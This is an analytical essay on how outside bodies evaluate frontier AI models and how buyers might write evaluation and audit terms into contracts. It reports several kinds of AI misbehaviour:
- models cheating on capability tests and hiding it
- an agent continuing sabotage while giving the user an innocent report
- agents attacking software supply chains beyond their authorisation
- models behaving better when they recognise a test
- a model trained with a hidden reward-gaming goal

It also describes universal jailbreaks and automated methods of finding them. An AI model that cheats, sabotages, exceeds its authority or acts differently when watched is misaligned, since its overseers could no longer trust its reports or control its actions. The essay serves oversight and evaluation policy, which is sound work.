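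Comparisons between two models tested under the same conditions are usually safer to rely on, because the testers' weaknesses affect both results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59% on one of the security firm's hacking suites, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category. A buyer can be fairly confident that Astra is better at hacking than Sol, but much less confident that Astra can't solve the hardest challenges.

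### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR (2026), one of the groups that reviewed the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long an expert takes over each task, records whether the model succeeds, and fits a curve that predicts success from the expert's time. Such a curve can be written as

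P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the expert's time, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate of a model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take an expert 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the four attempts are excluded, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about 16 hours.

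METR's results for Sol followed the same pattern:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The uncertainty is this large partly because long tasks are scarce. After an expansion in January, METR had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated also removed all the data for several of the informative tasks.

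METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment seems reasonable, but it relied partly on the vendor's own numbers.

A contract that required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours would have been useless here, because OpenAI could have cited the 11.3-hour figure and its customers the 71-hour one. The parties can agree in advance to use METR's standard method, but then a model that cheats more will score lower and look less dangerous. Buyers should ask for the cheating rate along with the time horizon.

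### Whether the safeguards hold

Capability testers want the filters off, while safeguard testers leave them on and act as a malicious user would. Safeguard testers ask for help that the vendor prohibits and try to get around the refusals. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works for nearly any forbidden question in a given field.

How much work it took to defeat a model's safeguards is a more useful question than whether they held, because specialists with enough time have generally found a jailbreak. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. Safe manufacturers have long used this sort of measure. American ratings state how many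 minutes a safe's door resists a skilled person with tools.

Safeguards that take experts seven hours to break will keep out a casual misuser but probably not a well-funded group. The figure can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so a figure based on experts working by hand may now overstate the protection. The vendor can loosen a filter after the test without changing the model. A coalition could require a retest every six months and whenever the filters change, and set a minimum number of expert hours that the safeguards must withstand. That minimum is the closest thing to a pass mark in safety testing, though a vendor could meet it by choosing weak experts.

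### Good behaviour under observation

Alignment is harder to test, because testers want to know what a model would do, which may depend on circumstances they haven't thought of.

AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with two earlier models. Each model worked as a research agent inside a simulated AI company and had to complete a whole task, such as adjusting the behaviour of a future model, without human help. In some of the 297 scenarios, the research threatened the tested model's continued operation. An automated grader and human reviewers searched the transcripts for sabotage and found none.

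In a less natural test, AISI gave each model a work history in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the research, then watched what the model did next. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 3%. Opus 4.7 never did. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, in 65% of cases its private reasoning discussed sabotage while its report to the user looked innocent. The figure was 5% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and AISI doesn't know why. Few customers will ever put a model in this position, though one agent could well take over another's unfinished work.

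Finding no spontaneous sabotage in 297 scenarios makes frequent sabotage unlikely but doesn't rule out rare sabotage. A model that sabotaged one task in a hundred would complete 297 tasks without sabotage only about 5% of the time (0.99^297). A model that sabotaged one in 10,000 would complete them without sabotage 97% of the time. If forty customers each gave the second model 1,000 tasks a day, they would together have about four cases of sabotage daily.

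Even this calculation assumes that the scenarios resemble real work and that the model behaves the same way in both. Souly, Kirk and colleagues ran an earlier version of the tests, and their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody would catch it, or when some other trigger is present. Such a model would pass every test that lacked the trigger. Auditors of the Karachi factory faced the same problem, if it is true that its managers set out fire extinguishers only for the audit.

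Two honest tests of the same model can disagree widely, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra clearly behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested whether its models stay within what a user has authorised, Astra overstepped in 0% of cases and Sol in 48%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

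AISI reached the opposite ranking. On 28 September 2026 it reported a test of pre-release Astra in which agents could attack the software supply chain, the shared code that many other programs depend on. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and the targets were out of bounds. With OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. The attacks were simulated and affected no real projects.

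Both results can be correct, because AISI tested with the filters off, whereas customers use the models with them on, and the two tests covered different situations. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra was the safer model, the opposite of what AISI's results suggest. In Astra's system card (the report published with a new model), OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability to recognise tests limits what its alignment results can show.

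### Recognising a test

A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by searching for remarks about tests in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. During an experimental training run meant to improve a model's abilities, the share of alignment scenarios in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%.

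At least part of the improvement came from the model's belief that it was being tested, not from greater honesty. Covert actions rose when the researchers altered the chain of thought to remove the idea that this was a test, and fell when they strengthened that idea. Nobody knows how much of the improvement this belief would account for in ordinary use.

Newer results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% with reasoning switched on. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in only 12.7% and 17.1% of cases. However, when the researchers asked the models to tell tests from real use, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet, by two or three percentage points in some settings. A model can evidently recognise a test without mentioning it, so the number of mentions is at best a minimum for how often it recognises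 one.

The same team tried to make its tests more realistic by copying the tools and layout of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Models then had to pick out which of two transcripts came from a test. When both showed ordinary programming, the best model got 62% right, and most did worse than guessing. But the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to every model. Realistic tools and layout don't fix this, because few people outside a test ever give an assistant an opportunity for sabotage. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if a model would be just as suspicious of the same high-stakes task in real use, because it would then behave as it had in the test. By April 2026, AISI reported that every model in its newer study could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

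Researchers disagree about how much tests can still show. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who thinks researchers are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more positive. He sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. This is useful to buyers, who could not have learned it without tests, but it concerns only current models.

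METR saw Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour, and took some comfort from this, because a developer that detects and reports crude misbehaviour would probably also detect something worse. If a future model showed far fewer bad habits, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. A clean report therefore isn't enough to show that a model is well behaved. This is unfair to vendors whose models are, but nobody has yet found a test result that would distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour.

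### What more access reveals

If a model's answers can mislead, testers can examine other evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups the options by how much access outside testers have to the model.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the product on sale | Little, since filters hide abilities and any warning comes too late |
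| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or with the filters off | Finds dangerous abilities before release |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each next word | Estimates unlikely answers from fewer samples |
| White-box | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't reach |

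A tester who can see a model's probabilities can read off how often it would give a particular one-word answer, even if that is only once in 10,000 tries, instead of asking tens of thousands of times. Retraining helps when a model performs badly on a test because it refuses or holds back. If a little extra training makes it perform well, it probably already had the ability.

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate kinds of access. An evaluator who knows what the developer's own tests found, and what it trained the model on, can look where problems are likely. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. Developers have some good reasons to limit access, since outsiders could leak trade secrets and a version of the model that never refuses would be valuable to criminals. Charnock and colleagues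 argue that developers could control most of these risks with methods used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms. Where a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can have white-box access, though usually not the training data.

Anthropic ran an unusually direct test of how much access helps auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. The researchers had planted documents claiming that the graders had certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes that didn't need it.

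Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the goal was. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the goal. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and questioning it. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does, and it did not find the goal.

Only one team had restricted access, so the difference could partly reflect skill or luck. The experiment also made the task easier for the winning teams, because the training data contained documents describing the quirks, which would not exist for a goal that arose by accident. The teams also knew there was something to find. Even so, the result is bad news for buyers, who normally have the same access as the losing team.

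Evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four, NPR reports. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames an imbalance of power that lets developers almost dictate terms to the people who test their models. A coalition could demand the 20 days on the evaluators' behalf.

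### The tests outsiders never saw

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

So the deciding evidence came from the developer's own tests. OpenAI seems to have acted responsibly, as it did on 7 August, when internal evaluations of Astra led it to announce in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities. But customers hear about such results mainly when the developer acts on them or publishes them. If another company had got the same results as OpenAI's for GPT-6.1 and released its model anyway, an outside evaluator with four days and a different set of tests might honestly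 have reported no serious problems.

The proposed clause would not have helped, because it covers only the tests that the outside body ran itself. A coalition could require the vendor to give the evaluator all of the vendor's pre-release safety results, including those it considers flawed, with a statement signed by a company officer that the set is complete. Checking that statement would take someone with access to the vendor's internal systems, such as an evaluator who works on site. Without such a person, the signed statement mainly helps after a leak, by making a false claim easier to punish.

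### What the clause is worth

An arbitrator could enforce the clause as it stands by comparing the date of the evaluator's report with the release date. A missing report is a breach. The clause also requires something that the law mostly doesn't. According to NPR, no law requires outside evaluations, although six large companies pledged at the White House in September to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

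But each part of the clause needs tightening. "A named body" lets the vendor pick any evaluator it likes. fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, as saying that clients can't really tell which evaluators are competent because the field has no accreditation. So the coalition should attach its own list of acceptable bodies and ideally choose from it at random, as the researchers did with the auditors in Gujarat.

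To "state what access it had," an evaluator should report the exact model version, how many working days it had, whether the filters were on, and what internal information it received. Several evaluators already publish such details, which is how we know SecureBio had four days. Stating the version also lets customers use the model-identity tests to check that they are getting the model the evaluator tested.

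Publication is harder. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR says that the review was for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's candour is admirable, but a coalition shouldn't have to rely on it. The contract can give the vendor ten days to remove trade secrets and no say over conclusions. Evaluators also have their own reasons to withhold some details. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes an argument by Canada's AI safety institute for being open about methods while keeping secret any material that could help someone build a weapon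 or attack a network. A report can leave that material out and still give the number of attempts and successes and explain how the evaluator scored cheating.

The clause doesn't require the vendor to do well on the tests. New York's hiring law has the same gap, but here the gap is partly deliberate. A high capability score isn't a breach, since customers often want a capable model. A minimum score for safeguards makes sense if the coalition picks the experts who test them. For alignment, requiring a clean record could do harm. A vendor that loses forty customers whenever an evaluator sees its model cheat has a strong reason to train away the visible signs of cheating. That is easier than training away the cheating itself, and it leaves everyone knowing less about the model. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought for a similar reason. The coalition would do better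 to require the vendor to publish, before release, the evaluator's findings and a plan for fixing any problems.

A careless vendor could satisfy even the improved clause. It could hire a body from the list, allow the full 20 days, publish an unflattering report and a vague plan, and still release the model on schedule. Customers would at least have the report, which might be quite informative about hacking or biological abilities, but a report that found no misalignment should reassure them only a little.

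Realistic tests can also cause incidents that the coalition's incident clause would not cover. In the exercise with seven models, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and agents took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The clause covers only systems under the vendor's control, and these agents were running on AISI's computers. A coalition that insists on outside tests should hold the evaluators to the same 72-hour deadline.

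## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who gets four days of login access can't tell whether a vendor has handed over all its own test results. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access to its internal systems and staff, has a better chance. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, on quite different terms.

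Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A developer's own staff may use a dangerous model long before its release. The risk also depends on the developer's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how it responds to an alarm. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to do embedded work itself, but the argument is sound.

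### Four levels of assurance

The fullest proposal for this kind of scrutiny, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), predates the breach. It calls for outsiders to use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to judge their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit can support.

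| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
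| AAL-4 | Nothing important; the auditor can rule out serious deception | The same, with evidence the company couldn't have faked | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. Their access can include a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach both technically and organisationally. At AAL-1, a developer might give the auditor its safety test logs, and the auditor would judge whether they support the developer's claims. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to know that no other logs exist. Financial auditors solve a similar problem with cash by asking the client's bank to confirm the balance, but no outsider keeps an independent record of every test and training run at an AI company. Hardware that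 can prove which software a machine ran might eventually provide such a record, but it is not ready to do so. If a coalition demanded AAL-4 today, developers would either refuse or falsely claim to meet it.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments write auditing requirements into public procurement, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. A private coalition could do the same in its contracts, but it shouldn't rely on a label such as AAL-2. The proposal includes an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, and neither exists yet for AI. Until they do, a vendor and a friendly auditor could call almost any review AAL-2. The contract should list what the auditor must be allowed to see and report.

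The contract should also include their recommendation that each finding state the assumptions it rests on and lapse when one of them fails. That way, buyers won't rely on an audit of August's model to judge the one that replaced it in November.

The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and the research lab Transluce, all three of which now assess OpenAI and would gain from more auditing. This is a reason to discount their enthusiasm a little, but it makes their admission about the top two levels more believable, since they would be among those doing the work.

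### The arrangements since September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him. On 29 September both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Those terms don't specify what the evaluators may see or publish.

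The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI have arranged with each evaluator. The middle-tier row describes terms that Anthropic offers, not an arrangement with a named evaluator. A dash marks a term that is unsettled or missing from the public accounts.

| Arrangement | Staff | Duration | Systems seen | Choice of interviewees | Who pays | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
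| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | 6 | — | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR, from donations | Yes, without approval | Narrow categories; METR may dispute them publicly |
| Anthropic, middle tier | — | — | More than the lowest tier | — | — | Yes, without approval | Allowed; evaluator may dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | — | — | Material for one chapter of a risk report | — | — | Only with approval | — |
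| Accenture at Anthropic | — | Five-year investment plan | Models and safeguards | — | Accenture and Anthropic both invest | More limited than METR's | — |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI pre-approves | — | Two reports, with limits on interview material | OpenAI may request them, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
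| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves each person | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts | OpenAI pre-approves | Transluce unpaid; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Yes, except on internal-only models | OpenAI may request them; Transluce may say if they mattered |
| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | — | METR takes no payment | — | — |
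| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Model internals during training | — | — | Will publish some findings; main audience is OpenAI | — |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest in the table. Six METR researchers have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

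METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, but this is too generous because a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and vary in size. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, that is around 500 working days in total. When METR and Redwood Research looked into the Hugging Face breach, three researchers had six days on site, or at most 18 working days. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident, as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote.

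### The access that Altman promised

In September, Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce had no reason to understate its access, so the critics are right on this point.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

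Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a test. Apollo could publish this if it found that the test was missing from the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions.

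METR had published its own proposal for how assessments should work on 14 October. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose refused access and redactions. Ideally, its experimenters would have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was "less expansive", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned.

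OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. In explaining the limits, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme at OpenAI, said that it gives deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

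These are real concerns. Someone with an employee's access could copy a model or carry a training method to a competitor. Anthropic agrees that no standards exist yet, and it also withholds its models' architecture. But Anthropic has the same kinds of secrets to protect and still gave METR far more access, so security can't explain the whole gap. The gap may narrow, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

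Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the programme and also say that it breaks Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord, which it plausibly does, and did not mention the promise. The accord is therefore too weak for a coalition to copy into a contract.

### Who controls the report

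In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, adds that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Within days Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. One of Reuters' sources said the talks were difficult because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be the best evidence of how risky its models are.

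METR ran into this problem in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major assessment to appear since then. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change came from AI itself. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

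METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was a combined index of benchmark scores, which it estimated had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

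Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a companion review, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The argument is good, but it also suited a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Buyers can't tell how much the redactions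 were motivated by safety and how much by commercial interest. They can see that something is missing, which they couldn't with an ordinary press release.

McCandlish said that this assessment was separate from the embedded programme. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but the embedded team's terms limit redactions to areas such as customer data, privileged material and certain details of model architecture. If Anthropic keeps to those limits, METR's next report should be more complete, unless Anthropic classifies most of what drives the speed-up as architecture.

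Buyers will have to wait for results from OpenAI's outside evaluators. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, and Apollo will report in two stages. Transluce may study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. If the worst behaviour appears in that model, customers won't hear about it, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full report.

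METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, and Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of transparency and accountability. A coalition shouldn't let a vendor present an evaluator's visit as an assurance that the evaluator didn't give.

### Who the evaluators depend on

Both companies choose their own evaluators. In Gujarat, auditors reported much more pollution once plants no longer chose and paid them. METR avoids part of this problem by refusing payment and relying on donations, but like every other evaluator in the table, it still needs an invitation from the company.

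Some evaluators have closer ties to the AI companies. Accenture, the consulting company, is working with Anthropic on evaluation through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also buys Claude for most of its workforce, with a standard allowance of $29 per employee per month (Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage*). It would spend about $35 million a year for every 100,000 employees who used the full allowance.

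Accenture earns money by helping other businesses deploy AI, so a damning report on Claude could embarrass it in front of clients for whom it had just installed Claude. This is a bigger worry than Accenture being a customer itself. Being a customer doesn't make it a lenient evaluator, since customers have reasons to want a safe product.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will spend much of its time helping OpenAI debug its training runs. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also writes that The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be valuable for safety, but a coalition shouldn't accept it as an independent evaluation.

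### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a great deal from employees, and OpenAI's employees received a warning around the start of October, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied doing so (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).

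OpenAI said in a 9 October post that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said there had been a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It has not said publicly what the further breach was. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and attributes this to OpenAI's track record.

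Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing OpenAI's investigation. Both accounts may be partly true, because a researcher can break a rule on confidential files and also be an unwelcome critic. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with an outside evaluator. Some will say less to Apollo as a result, and Apollo will not be able to tell which ones.

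### What to write into the contract

A coalition doesn't have to invent terms. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, and OpenAI agreed that Transluce could publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. Both companies let evaluators say when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Since one vendor or the other has accepted nearly all of this, neither can easily call it impossible. A clause could read:

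> The vendor shall arrange for an evaluator from the attached list to publish a report on the vendor's safety practices by 31 March each year. The vendor's agreement with the evaluator shall contain these terms:
>
> 1. The evaluator may publish its findings without the vendor's approval. The vendor has ten working days to request redactions.
> 2. The report shall list every request for access to a model, record or staff member, and state whether the vendor granted, limited or refused it.
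> 3. The report shall state where and why the vendor removed information, and which conclusions depend on that information. The vendor may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable.
> 4. The report shall state whether the evaluation met each condition in the version of AEF-1 attached to this contract.
> 5. The vendor shall not punish an employee for answering the evaluator's questions.

The fourth term goes beyond what Transluce has promised. An evaluator can use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it worked under without meeting all of the standard's requirements, so buyers need to know which ones it missed.

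| Term | What buyers can confirm from the report | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | That a report came out, and when | Whether the evaluator softened a finding to get invited back |
| Refused access | Every refusal the evaluator recorded | Records it never knew to ask for |
| Redactions | How much is missing and which conclusions it affects | Whether the vendor had a good reason |
| AEF-1 | Which conditions the evaluator says it met | Conditions whose proof lies in private contracts or accounts |
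| Protection for employees | Nothing | Whether anyone suffered for talking |

An arbitrator could enforce the first four terms by reading the report or finding that none exists. The deadline is the main safeguard against a veto, because without it buyers could not tell a report the vendor had blocked from one the evaluator was still writing. For the fifth term, the coalition could ask the evaluator to interview anyone who left the vendor's safety teams during the year, although some may have signed confidentiality agreements.

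A careless vendor could still refuse almost everything and accept a long list of refusals. That list would embarrass the vendor, unlike a safety policy it writes about itself, but embarrassment may not deter it. The contract should therefore let members leave if the evaluator states that refused access or redactions prevented it from reaching a conclusion on a listed question, such as whether the vendor's monitoring covers all internal use of its models. The arbitrator would then only have to check that the evaluator made this statement.

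This makes the evaluator's statements matter more, so the vendor will want a lenient evaluator even more than before. Choosing the evaluator at random from the coalition's list helps here too, and the members can pay the evaluator through a common fund. If six evaluators each cost $400,000 a year, forty members would each pay $60,000. These figures are illustrative, and a group like METR might not accept the money, but Anthropic says nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

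## The level of catastrophic risk

An evaluator who spends months inside a developer can learn how its staff test models and respond to alarms. Buyers may care most, though, about how likely the vendor is to cause a catastrophe. A coalition could write a limit into the contract, such as "The vendor's chance of causing a catastrophe shall be below 1 in 1,000 a year", and define a catastrophe as, say, an event that kills at least 10,000 people. But neither side could prove to an arbitrator that the vendor had met or broken this clause.

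### What a clean record proves

The vendor would probably point first to its record, since no AI company has caused a disaster on that scale. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of n years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. To find out how much a clean record rules out, statisticians look for the p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

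(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so once n is above about 30, the 95% upper bound is very close to p = 3/n. To bring that bound down to 1 in 1,000, the vendor needs about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

| Years without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

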